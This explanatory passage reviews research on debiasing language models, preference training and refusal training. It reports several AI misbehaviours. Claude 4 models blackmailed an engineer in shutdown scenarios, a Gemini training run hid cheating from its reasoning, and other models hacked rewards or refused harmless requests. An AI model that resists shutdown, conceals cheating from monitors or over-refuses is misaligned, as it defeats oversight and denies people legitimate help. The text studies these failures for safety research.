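BiasEdit reduces social bias by changing the weights in one part of the model. It trains small "editor" networks to calculate the changes. One loss pushes the model to give a stereotyped sentence and its opposite the same probability, and another keeps its predictions for unrelated sentences as they were.

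Prompt debiasing adds an instruction to the prompt, such as "treat all genders equally", and a few examples of unbiased statements, without changing the model. It works even when a developer can't access the weights, but it depends on the model following the instruction.

A debiasing module is an adapter trained to hide one attribute, and the developer can remove it when that attribute matters. Kumar and colleagues built separate adapters for gender and age. They give the example of a search engine that should ignore gender when someone asks how to become a CEO, but may need it when someone asks about early signs of pregnancy.

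They also compared their modules with repeated projection on a task where BERT predicted people's occupations from online biographies. As in their other tests, they then trained a new classifier to recover gender from the model's features. Guessing would score 50%.

| Method | Occupation accuracy | Gender recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 85.1% | 67.2% |
| Repeated projection | 66.3% | 50.5% |
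| Group-hiding penalty, full fine-tuning | 84.2% | 58.4% |
| Group-hiding penalty, separate adapter | 84.9% | 58.9% |

Projection hid gender almost perfectly but lowered accuracy by nearly 19 points. The adapter barely reduced accuracy, but about half of the recoverable gender information remained.

### What StereoSet and ICAT measure

Chand and colleagues measured bias with StereoSet, a set of short contexts that each have three possible continuations. After a sentence about a Hispanic neighbour, for example, one continuation is that he doesn't speak English, another is that he went to college and teaches, and the third is an unrelated remark about dogs. They compared the probabilities a model assigned to the three continuations.

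The coherence score, which StereoSet calls the language modelling score, is the percentage of items for which the model prefers at least one of the relevant continuations to the unrelated one. The stereotype score is the percentage for which it prefers the stereotype to its opposite, so 50 is neutral. The ICAT score combines them:

ICAT = coherence × min(stereotype score, 100 − stereotype score) / 50

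| Coherence | Stereotype score | ICAT |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 60 | 90 × 40/50 = 72 |
| 80 | 55 | 80 × 45/50 = 72 |
| 90 | 40 | 90 × 40/50 = 72 |

A fix that moved a model from the first row to the second would make it less stereotyped and noticeably worse at language, but its ICAT score would not change. ICAT also scores a preference for stereotypes the same as an equally strong preference for their opposites.

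Chand and colleagues say that a model guessing at random scores 50. Under their definition of coherence, however, a random ranking puts one of the two relevant sentences first two-thirds of the time, which gives a coherence and an ICAT of about 67. A score of 72 is therefore not far above guessing.

### Damage to biases that nobody targeted

Chand and colleagues tested ten models with 1 billion to 7 billion weights, including versions of Llama, Gemma, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek. They applied four methods to each model, targeting one kind of bias at a time (race, gender, religion or profession), and measured all four kinds after each of the 160 runs.

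| Method | Runs in which the targeted stereotype score fell |
|---|---|
| Weight editing (BiasEdit) | 72.5% |
| Instruction in the prompt | 45.0% |
| Projection at five layers | 42.5% |
| Projection at one layer | 35.0% |

A method with random effects would lower the score in about half of its runs, and only weight editing did better than that. Its result may overstate how well weight editing works, because the researchers trained the editor networks on StereoSet items. Its effects also varied much more between models than those of the other methods. The count includes every fall in the score as a success, even a fall from 50 to 40, which means a neutral model has become biased in the other direction.

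ICAT for the targeted bias improved significantly in only 20.6% of runs. For the other biases, it worsened significantly in 31.5% of measurements. When the methods targeted race, the average ICAT fell by 1.70 points for race and by 3.20 for profession. Targeting profession itself lowered the profession score by almost as much, 3.16 points.

These averages don't establish that the models became more prejudiced about professions, because ICAT can fall with no change in stereotyping. If a model's stereotype score stays at 60 and its coherence falls from 90 to 86, its ICAT falls by 3.2 points. The statistical evidence is also fairly weak. Both profession results pass the usual 5% test, but neither would pass a standard correction for testing 16 pairs of targeted and measured biases.

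Some runs reduced the targeted kind of stereotyping but increased other kinds, while others reduced both. Religion had the largest side effects, both increases and decreases. Chand and colleagues suggest that religion is closely tied to race, gender and profession in the training text, which fits the example of overlapping directions. They also point out that a small sample exaggerates swings. StereoSet's religion section has only 78 items, compared with 976 for race, so one changed answer moves the religion score by 1.3 points and the race score by 0.1.

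A falling stereotype score can be a sign that a model has become less coherent. In one of the three most beneficial spillovers, coherence dropped by more than 20%. Coherence fell on average in seven of the ten models, and smaller models generally lost more, so the damage might be milder in models with more than 7 billion parameters. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen became both less coherent and more stereotyped.

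Chand and colleagues cite critics who found spelling and grammar errors in StereoSet, as well as "stereotypes" that don't clearly correspond to any harm. Chand and colleagues also measured the side effects of only one fix at a time, so their study doesn't show whether a fix for race and a fix for gender would add up.

### Combining debiasing modules

Kumar and colleagues' adapters give some evidence about that. In the small BERT, separate adapters avoided the conflict between hiding gender and hiding age. The results for a larger BERT, with about 110 million weights, allow a full comparison:

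| What the adapters hide | Gender recovered | Age group recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70.0% | 42.9% |
| Gender only | 52.8% | 28.1% |
| Age only | 59.2% | 21.2% |
| Both | 51.6% | 22.0% |

The joint reductions are smaller than the sum of the separate reductions by about 10 points for gender and 16 points for age. Most of that shortfall arises because scores can't fall much below guessing, which scores 50% for gender and 20% for age. If each adapter removed the same share of the information with or without the other, the joint scores would be 51.3% and 20.4%. The gender result is very close to this. The age result is somewhat worse than this and about 0.7 points worse than hiding age alone, though three runs per method are too few to be sure of a difference this small.

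Here the side effects were helpful. Hiding gender also hid much of the information about age, and vice versa, perhaps because the two are correlated among the people who wrote the tweets. Accuracy on the main task didn't suffer. But Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that hiding an attribute doesn't guarantee that the model works equally well for every group. The hiding can also be incomplete. In a hate-speech classifier, a new classifier could still recover the writer's race, which the researchers had inferred from dialect, with 73.5% accuracy, down from 95.9%.

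More recent methods combine different kinds of fix. *Multiple-Debias* (2026) combines swapped-word training data in several languages with self-debiasing, which uses a model's own ability to recognise bias to penalise biased output. On the multilingual models mBERT and XLM-R, the combination reduced bias more than either part alone. Both models are several years old and much smaller than current assistants.

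A fix learned in one language may not work in another. *Iterative Multilingual Spectral Attribute Erasure* (2025) reports that an older erasure method, trained on English to remove information about age, raised mBERT's bias score on Spanish text from 12.9 to 15.0. When trained on Spanish, the same method lowered the score to 12.4. The paper's own method, which uses several languages together, reduced bias more consistently than single-language methods.

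In *Debias It Yourself*, Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) taught three language models five techniques that psychologists use to reduce prejudice in people. They did this with examples in the prompt, with fine-tuning, or by guiding the models to revise their own answers. Fine-tuning combined with revision, and revision alone, had the two best average ranks in a comparison with eleven other methods. Because revision did so well alone, the ranking doesn't show how much fine-tuning added. Kinds of bias that the methods had not targeted also fell by up to 14.8%, so the harmful spillovers in Chand and colleagues' study are not inevitable.

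### Whether debiasing survives adaptation

In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested whether a developer can debias a pretrained model once and then fine-tune it for many tasks. They used RoBERTa on two tasks, predicting an occupation from a biography without pronouns and recognising toxic comments on Wikipedia.

In one study, researchers removed gender directions from a model's word representations by projection before fine-tuning, at strengths up to 50 times the standard one. This reduced the pretrained model's tendency to link occupations with "he" or "she", but had almost no effect on the fine-tuned classifier, which was still about 1.3 times as likely to identify a surgeon correctly from a man's biography as from a woman's. A classifier trained without pretraining showed a similar pattern of bias across occupations, with a correlation of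 0.93.

The fine-tuning data explained far more than pretrained bias did. Across occupations, a 10% increase in the share of biographies about women was associated with a 6.5% rise in accuracy on women's biographies relative to men's. Reducing pretrained bias by as much as projection did for nurses was associated with a change of only 0.5%. In the toxicity task, the pretrained model's negative associations mattered more, but still less than how often each group's name appeared in toxic training comments.

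The linear model of pretraining suggests why debiasing the starting weights makes little difference. Fine-tuning resets the weights on every feature that appears in the new data, and biographies of surgeons and nurses contain plenty of words associated with gender. The language model therefore learns the same associations again during fine-tuning.

Steed and colleagues found that rebalancing the data, as that explanation would suggest, didn't work either. When they evened out the numbers of men's and women's biographies in each occupation, the pretrained model's biases hardly changed. On Waterbirds, balancing the backgrounds worked very well. The difference may be that men's and women's biographies still use different words after balancing, so equal numbers remove only part of the cue.

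The effects of debiasing can last through fine-tuning under some conditions. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) proposed reducing bias while fine-tuning a model on one task, then fine-tuning the debiased model on another task without further debiasing. Steed and colleagues cite this work as evidence that an intermediate step can reduce bias in later tasks. This step trains the whole network on a related problem, so it may change the model more than removing a direction from the word representations does.

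The pretrained model's biases matter more when a developer only prompts it. Sivakumar and colleagues found that gender biases before and after prompting were strongly correlated, and they present this as a correction to the idea that bias doesn't transfer. In their tests, Llama 3 models and others had to decide which of two people a pronoun referred to. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, a simple prompt reduced bias from 27.7% to 7.3% when the grammar settled the answer, but bias rose slightly, from 46.0% to 48.7%, when the sentence was ambiguous. Evidently, the prompt helped the model with grammar, but the model still relied on stereotypes when grammar gave no answer.

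None of the several debiasing prompts tested reduced bias consistently across models, tasks and groups. Changing the number of examples in the prompt, or including more examples that contradicted stereotypes, sometimes reduced the bias but left its pattern across occupations almost unchanged.

Sivakumar and colleagues argue that earlier studies may have missed transfer because they used different measures before and after adaptation. This mismatch could weaken the correlations in Steed and colleagues' study, but it doesn't change the result that projection left the surgeon gap in place. The two studies are compatible if fine-tuning overwrites a bias and prompting doesn't.

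### Hiring decisions in realistic settings

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested prompt debiasing on interview decisions. They gave models résumés that were identical except for names associated with Black or White, male or female candidates, and asked whether to offer an interview. Each prompt included one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a short reminder of discrimination law to detailed fairness principles.

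In a simple version of the task, the instructions kept the gaps in interview rates close to zero. Karvonen and Marks then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 percentage points, in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Across all the tests, the gaps reached 12 points and consistently favoured Black over White candidates and women over men.

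The effect was hard to predict. Asking the three commercial systems to reason before answering removed the gap, but telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. Removing the language about diversity on Meta's careers page, a possible cause, made little difference.

Reading the models' reasoning didn't expose the bias either. The researchers checked 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet had changed its decision when only the demographic signal changed, and its reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

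Their alternative was to edit the activations of open models at every layer. They found a direction u_d for each attribute d by comparing the average activations for two groups, such as men and women, in a separate synthetic dataset. The edit is

h′ = h − Σ (h · u_d − b_d)u_d

where the sum covers race and gender, and b_d is the midpoint between the two groups' average values. If those averages are 6 and 4 along the race direction, the edit gives every candidate a value of 5. Plain projection would set the value to 0, which may be far from anything the model normally encounters. In preliminary tests, setting the values to zero left Gemma 3 unable to give valid answers.

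With the midpoint edit, the gaps were typically below 1 point and always below 2.5, even in the realistic settings. Scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, fell only slightly for three of the four models (0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 for Gemma 2 27B and 1.1 for Gemma 3 27B), but fell by 3.7 points for Gemma 3 12B.

The edit also worked on a cue that wasn't used to build it. Karvonen and Marks removed the names from applications and added membership of a college alumni network, either at a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or at Georgetown or Emory. The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges, and the edit greatly reduced that gap. Deleting names would not have helped, because the college still indicated the candidate's likely race.

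Editing race and gender at once can leave a small trace of each in the other. After the edit, a candidate's value along the race direction is

b_race − (h · u_gender − b_gender)(u_gender · u_race)

If the overlap between the two directions is 0.2 and the candidate's original gender value was 3 above the midpoint, the race value ends up 0.6 below its own midpoint. This offset disappears if the directions are perpendicular. The low gaps suggest that it mattered little here, but Karvonen and Marks report the two edits together, so their results don't measure whether one edit changes the effect of the other. The models also received the anti-bias instructions throughout, so the results compare an instruction plus an edit with an instruction alone.

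The test was still simpler than real hiring, since it generally had no detailed job description and covered only two racial groups and two genders. Developers who use a commercial model through its maker's website or programming interface usually can't edit its activations.

### Audits of newer models

Racial bias in hiring recommendations has changed direction in some newer models. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on matched pairs of applications for about 6,000 real job advertisements. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, recommended White candidates for interview 2.1 percentage points more often than Black candidates. Every model from 2024 or later had either no significant racial gap or one that favoured Black candidates, by up to 3.0 points. GPT-5.4 mini, released in March 2026, had no significant gap by race or gender.

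Because of this reversal, an adjustment that raised Black candidates' scores would have narrowed the gap in GPT-3.5 Turbo but would widen it in many later models. Karvonen and Marks's edit moves both groups to the midpoint, so it doesn't require knowing which group a model favours.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons between racial or gender groups was significant after correction for multiple tests. Being listed first among four candidates raised a candidate's rank by 0.11 places, an effect at least as large as any demographic effect they measured.

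Their study also casts doubt on the usual way of testing. When the four applications differed only in the candidates' names, the models always ranked them equal and usually recognised the request as a fairness test. But they also ranked candidates equal when only a hobby differed, so the ties are little evidence about racial bias. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore relied on groups of candidates with different qualifications, which the models rarely recognised as a test. Their prompts were minimal, so the study is closer to Karvonen and Marks's simple setting than to the realistic one where the instructions failed.

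Decisions can also be unstable when the average difference between groups is zero. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) compared Indian surnames associated with disadvantaged castes and tribes with other surnames, and found no overall effect in four open models. Yet GPT-OSS-120B gave the same weak résumé 55 out of 100 under one name and 78 under another. Such cases, which the researchers picked out afterwards, didn't all favour the same group, so they suggest erratic scoring more than consistent prejudice. A method that removes an average difference between groups wouldn't necessarily make scores more stable.

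The result also depends on which decision an auditor measures. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) tested five mostly older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, on estimating salaries for 2,484 résumés. Each résumé had male and female versions with the same work history, education and skills. Every model gave the male versions higher average estimates, by 1.0% to 2.8%, whether it was playing an ordinary recruiter or a senior one. In Gao and colleagues' audit, by contrast, most models from 2024 onwards favoured women for interviews.

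Part of the salary gap came from wording, because the male versions used adjectives such as "decisive" and the female versions used ones such as "empathetic". When Keita and colleagues varied the wording and the identity details separately, the name, title and pronouns accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap where they had a detectable effect. A developer who tuned a fix on interview decisions alone could therefore leave the salary gap in place or widen it.

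## Training on human preferences and stated principles

Each debiasing method targets a difference that someone has defined and measured. Much of what people want from an assistant is harder to define, so preference training has people choose the better of two answers and trains the model to produce answers like the ones they chose. Liu and colleagues conjectured that this would complement the statistical fixes. Their conjecture is most plausible if preference training at least does not reduce fairness or truthfulness, but early measurements suggested that it can.

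### From ranked answers to a reward

The best-known form of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three stages. In the first, the developer fine-tunes the model on demonstrations, which are good answers to sample prompts. The loss for each demonstration is −log π(y|x), where π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x.

Next, people compare answers to the same prompt. If they rank four answers, the developer can split the ranking into six pairs. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r. For a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, its loss is

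−log [exp r(x, y_w) / (exp r(x, y_w) + exp r(x, y_l))]

The fraction is the predicted chance that a person prefers y_w. If y_w scores 2 and the other response scores 1, that chance is 73% and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are reversed, the loss is 1.31. Adding 5 to both scores changes neither the chance nor the loss, because both depend only on the difference.

In the last stage, the language model writes its own answers, and reinforcement learning raises the average of

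r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

The second term is the KL penalty on drift from the starting model π₀, which was trained on demonstrations. The ideal solution gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β). Suppose the starting model gives a curt answer 80% of the time and a helpful one 20% of the time, and their rewards are 0 and 1. The helpful answer's share rises to 40% if β is 1, to 65% if β is 0.5 and to over 99.9% if β is 0.1. With a small β, the outcome therefore depends almost entirely on the reward model, including its mistakes.

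Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model. Rearranging the ideal solution gives

r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + a term that is the same for every answer to x

Substituting this into the reward model's loss cancels the shared term and leaves a loss for the language model itself:

−log σ(β log[π(y_w|x) / π₀(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x) / π₀(y_l|x)])

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The developer can train directly on the pairs, without having the model generate new answers. But the loss depends only on how the two probabilities change relative to each other. If the preferred answer becomes half as likely and the rejected one a quarter as likely, the loss falls, although the model gives the preferred answer less often.

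### Five properties before and after

*More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2024) measured the effects of these stages on four language models that are now old, three from the Pythia family (1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion weights) and the 7-billion-weight version of the original Llama. The training data were about 100,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's public collection of conversations, in which people had chosen the more helpful or less harmful reply. The researchers fine-tuned each model on the chosen answers, then applied either DPO or PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The reward model for PPO picked the answer people preferred in 69% of new pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

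| Property | Test | Average relative change | Stage mainly responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | The most toxic of five continuations of a prompt | Negligible | None |
| Stereotypes | Agreeing with 1,152 stereotyped statements | Agreement up 150% | Demonstrations |
| Ethics | Failing to recognise 983 wrong actions as wrong | Failures down 31% | All stages |
| Truthfulness | Choosing the true answer to 817 questions | Accuracy down 25% | Demonstrations |
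| Privacy | Revealing details that the user had called private | Leaks up 12% | PPO or DPO |

Toxicity rose slightly after training on the demonstrations, possibly because the model was imitating the chosen answers, 5.7% of which a toxicity detector flagged. It fell slightly after PPO or DPO, possibly because the model was learning to prefer those answers to the rejected ones, 8.6% of which the detector flagged.

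The only clear improvement was in the ethics test, where the share of wrong actions that the models failed to recognise fell from 56.8% to 38.3% with PPO and 40.3% with DPO. This result is less convincing than it looks, because every action in the test was wrong and the models were asked whether it was wrong, so "yes" was always the right answer. In the stereotype test, "yes" was always the bad answer, so a model that said yes to everything would get a perfect score for ethics and the worst possible score for stereotypes. Li and colleagues suggest that training made the models more inclined to agree with users, which could account for much of both results. Adding some harmless actions to the ethics test would have helped to separate moral judgement from agreement.

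The fall in truthfulness conflicts with developers' early evaluations, in which preference training improved truthfulness, so the effect evidently depends on the data and the starting model. Most of the fall came from training the models to imitate the chosen answers, before they had learned from any comparisons. The study is therefore better evidence against using general-purpose conversations as demonstrations than against learning from preferences.

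Li and colleagues also estimated how much individual training examples contributed to each change and proposed removing the most damaging ones, but they didn't retrain the models without those examples. They also didn't test a statistical fix on top of preference training. Their results show that preference training can leave a lot for such a fix to correct, but not whether the two would work well together.

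### Whose preferences count

Building worst-group protection into preference training tests the conjecture more directly. Ramesh and colleagues did this in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) by applying group DRO to DPO. They averaged each group's loss over the pairs that group ranked, whereas ordinary DPO in effect weights each group by how many pairs it supplied.

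Suppose 80% of the pairs come from people who prefer answer A to answer B, and 20% from people who prefer B. Let p be the chance of preferring A implied by the trained model's probabilities.

| Objective | Best p | Majority's loss | Minority's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all pairs | 0.8 | 0.22 | 1.61 |
| Worst group | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

When two groups of people prefer different answers, training a model to serve the minority better makes it serve the majority worse. There may be no answer that suits both groups, unless the prompt identifies the group and the model can learn a different answer for each. Waterbirds doesn't have this conflict because every picture has one correct label, so a model that classifies by the bird can do well on both groups.

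Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned language models on opinion data from around the world and improved results for the groups that ordinary training had served worst. Robustness and fairness fixes can therefore work in one objective. But the models improved at matching each group's preferences, which is different from treating groups fairly or telling them the truth. If a group prefers flattery, the model learns to match that preference too. Jian and Yang's TPO, the 2026 successor described earlier, at least allows for errors in the recorded preferences.

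### Three ways to teach refusal

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared three ways of training newer models to refuse harmful requests, using base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B. Two were forms of imitation, ordinary supervised fine-tuning and a version that added written reasoning to each example to justify the decision. The third was ORPO, a preference method that learns from pairs of answers but, unlike DPO, has no penalty for drifting from a starting model.

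The table gives the share of 2,000 disguised harmful requests that succeeded, followed by the share of 250 harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model refused. Lower is better for both.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.5% / 6.0% | 59.1% / 0.4% | 51.2% / 17.2% |
| Supervised | 47.8% / 59.6% | 44.2% / 36.0% | 35.3% / 62.4% |
| Supervised, with reasoning | 45.3% / 42.8% | 38.6% / 0.8% | 36.6% / 24.0% |
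| Preference (ORPO) | 21.8% / 34.4% | 3.4% / 31.6% | 18.8% / 32.0% |

Preference training stopped the most attacks on every model, but each model then refused about a third of the harmless requests. Adding reasoning to supervised training reduced needless refusals on all three models, but barely changed how often disguised attacks succeeded on two of them. On a separate test of 420 requests in seven styles, however, adding reasoning cut the share of attacks that succeeded on Llama from 34.3% to 6.7%.

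The two supervised methods used 4,000 safety examples and 16,000 ordinary ones. ORPO trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, so it used 11,179 prompts built from the safety data. This difference in training data may explain some of ORPO's strength and some of its needless refusals.

Nguyen and colleagues then looked inside the models for three desirable properties: refusal should not depend on a few fragile components, making a model safer should not reduce its general ability, and a developer should be able to correct the behaviour with small, local edits. They tested the last two by adding a multiple of a "refusal direction" to the activations, much as projection methods subtract a gender direction.

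None of the methods achieved all three. In Llama, a moderate edit reduced accuracy on general-knowledge questions to zero, from 35.5% in the version with supervised training and 28.5% in the ORPO version. Gemma's accuracy stayed stable. Steering its ORPO version away from refusal reduced needless refusals from 31.2% to 20.4%, with a marginal rise in successful attacks. Editing a single attention head, one of the small units that move information between words, failed in both models and led to endless repetition in Llama.

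Nguyen and colleagues call this a trilemma, a stronger claim than their evidence supports. They count the extra computation that reasoning requires against that method, although computation is not one of the three properties. Llama's knowledge scores were also close to the 25% expected from guessing before any edit, so its collapse may be weak evidence about a more capable model. They also didn't try preference training on answers that include reasoning, the obvious way to get the benefits of both methods. The results don't rule this out, since one method blocked more attacks and the other caused fewer needless refusals in two of the three models.

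### Teaching the reasons

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes what Anthropic did after Claude 4 models behaved badly in fictional dilemmas. In one dilemma, an AI agent learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and finds evidence of the engineer's affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair.

The researchers trace this mainly to a gap in the training data. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations, but in the dilemmas the model acted on its own with software tools. They think that in such unfamiliar settings the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including science fiction about dangerous AI. Consistent with this explanation, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved better when the AI in the scenario was called Claude than when it had another name.

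Kutasov and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 further training of several kinds and measured its average rate of misbehavior across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Further training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Behaving well in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning in the answers | 30 million | 3% |
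| A larger set of the same | 85 million | 1% |
| Advising users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | 1% |

The examples in the second row showed the right behaviour in situations very like the test, but they barely helped. Most of the improvement came from explaining the reasons for the behaviour. Although the advice data consists of conversations in which the user faces the dilemma and the AI only comments on it, it worked as well as 28 times as much text about dilemmas like the test.

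The model trained on advice also misbehaved least on a broader automated audit. Training directly on test-like dilemmas had reduced misbehavior on the test without a matching improvement on the audit. Such training is risky because it removes a warning sign without fixing the problem. Anthropic had used such data for Claude Sonnet 4.5. That model almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the newer methods.

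The quality of the advice mattered more than its subject. In the full procedure, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, barely lower than with no further training.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories in which AIs behave admirably. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail, but training on a large set of these documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Models learned the constitution's content better from documents than from conversations containing the same information. The researchers don't fully understand why, but they suspect it is because models have already learned to take in facts from documents.

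The researchers report that the improvements from documents, high-quality conversations and varied reinforcement learning "stack on top of each other". The evidence is strongest for combining documents with reinforcement learning. The researchers prepared four versions of a small Claude model, three of them trained on the constitution documents, and gave all four the same reinforcement learning. The versions trained on the documents kept their advantage, and the researchers describe the interaction as positive. No version was trained on the high-quality conversations without the documents, so the experiment can't show whether the gains from those two add up.

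The reinforcement learning in that experiment also rewarded harmless behaviour, so it was an easy test of whether the earlier training would last. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their methods to prevent reward hacking if later training encourages it.

### A penalty that hid the evidence

A reward or penalty can also make a problem harder to see. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well as its work. The run was small and not part of any released model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

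Words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of cheating in its solutions increased by 26%. The share of cheating cases in which the model's reasoning gave no hint of cheating rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. If the number of cheating cases also grew by 26%, unmentioned cheating roughly quadrupled, while openly mentioned cheating fell by only about a tenth. A developer who tracked only the wording would have thought the penalty was working well.

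In a comparable run where the training signal was not based on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before. This supports Google's view that the penalty on the reasoning caused the change, and its policy of not penalising reasoning. Two safety measures conflict here, because reading a model's reasoning helps people catch cheating, and a penalty that reaches the reasoning makes this less effective.

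Google's case is an unusually clear example of a wider problem. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) argue that rewards and safety scores can both improve while the property they stand for remains uncertain. They treat this as a version of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

### Ten failures, separately and together

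*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reported the widest recent set of targeted fixes. AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 searched for ways to train ten failures out of open models with about 2 to 7 billion weights. The failures included flattery, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations and reward hacking, and covered much of what Li and colleagues had found getting worse. Each attempt could use about 30 minutes of training on one GPU.

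For each benchmark, the score was the share of the remaining gap that a method closed:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A rise from 60% to 90% closes 75% of the gap. The agents had to maximise the geometric mean of the gap closed across three to five benchmarks per failure, which is lower than the ordinary average when results are uneven. Closing 80%, 80% and 10%, for example, gives 40% rather than 57%. This made it harder to succeed by fitting one test, and the researchers found that optimising for a single benchmark did not produce results that carried over.

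According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the share of the gap closed ranged from 26% to 96%, depending on the failure. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Preference training was among the main tools, and 95% of the methods proposed for power-seeking used it, mostly as DPO. Across all ten failures, 74% of methods trained a model partly on its own outputs, an approach that earlier results on forgetting would favour.

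Chen and colleagues did not combine the ten separate fixes, and could not easily have done so because they had developed them on five different models. They measured side effects on general knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following, and rejected any method that clearly damaged one of these. However, a drop usually had to exceed 11 to 13 points to count. Instruction-following fell with all ten chosen methods, by 9.5 to 12.0 points for five of them. Each fall was within its own margin of error, but ten falls out of ten are hard to attribute to chance. Mathematics fell by 10.0 points with the fix for reward hacking. The side-effect checks on the separate fixes did not cover the other nine failures, so a fix for flattery could have increased deception without anyone noticing.

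The researchers took that possibility seriously in a second set of experiments, citing Africa and Mani's finding that consistency training can strengthen bad habits. They had agents look for a single course of training that would reduce all ten failures at once in open models with 32 billion and 72 billion weights, and the agents succeeded on both. They then gave Claude Sonnet 5 the same task for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, taken before most of its safety training. This time the researchers rejected any attempt that significantly worsened one of the ten failures, made the model refuse more harmless requests or made it more likely to recognise that it was being tested.

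Sonnet 5 used about 2,400 training examples to close 65% of the gap on an automated audit, after more than 50 attempts in about 60 hours. The released Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full safety training, closed 72%. The 65% is probably a little too high because it is the best of many noisy scores. The result still makes it unlikely that reducing one of these failures must worsen another. It doesn't show that ten fixes developed separately would add up, because the agents could discard every combination that failed. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the gains would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

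## Fixes applied one after another

Unlike the agents in the ten-failure experiments, few developers judge a whole course of training at once. A company typically takes an assistant that its maker has already trained to be safe, fine-tunes it on the company's own data, then compresses it to make it cheaper to run. Each step minimises its own loss, which has no term for preserving what the earlier steps achieved.

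In the earlier example, training on the conflicting penalties (θ − 1)² and (θ + 1)² at the same time ends in a compromise. Minimizing one and then the other ends at the second penalty's minimum, which undoes the first fix entirely. A real network has many more parameters, and training usually stops before reaching a minimum, so an earlier fix can survive, as the effects of Anthropic's training on constitution documents did.

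### Harmless data and weaker refusals

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when the new data are harmless. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo, both already trained to refuse harmful requests, on widely used collections of ordinary instructions and helpful answers. They then gave the models 330 harmful requests in 11 categories and had GPT-4 rate the answers. Both models gave more harmful answers than before, although the effect was smaller than when the fine-tuning data were harmful.

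Qi and colleagues suggested two possible causes. The models may have forgotten some of their safety training, as CLIP forgets how to recognise flowers. Or data containing only helpful answers may teach a model to help with every request. They give the example of a developer who turns an assistant into a tutor for high-school students and relies on its original safety training. The tutor may teach well, so nobody notices that it has become less likely to refuse harmful requests.

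### Safety in the first few words

A year later, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) proposed a more specific explanation in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to the same 330 requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base version of the model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When they started each of its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. The base model had already learned from ordinary text that a refusal usually continues as a refusal.

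Safety training can therefore succeed by changing only the first few tokens of an answer (a token is a word or a piece of one). If a harmful answer h consists of an opening h₁ and a continuation h₂, its probability is

π(h|x) = π(h₁|x) × π(h₂|x, h₁)

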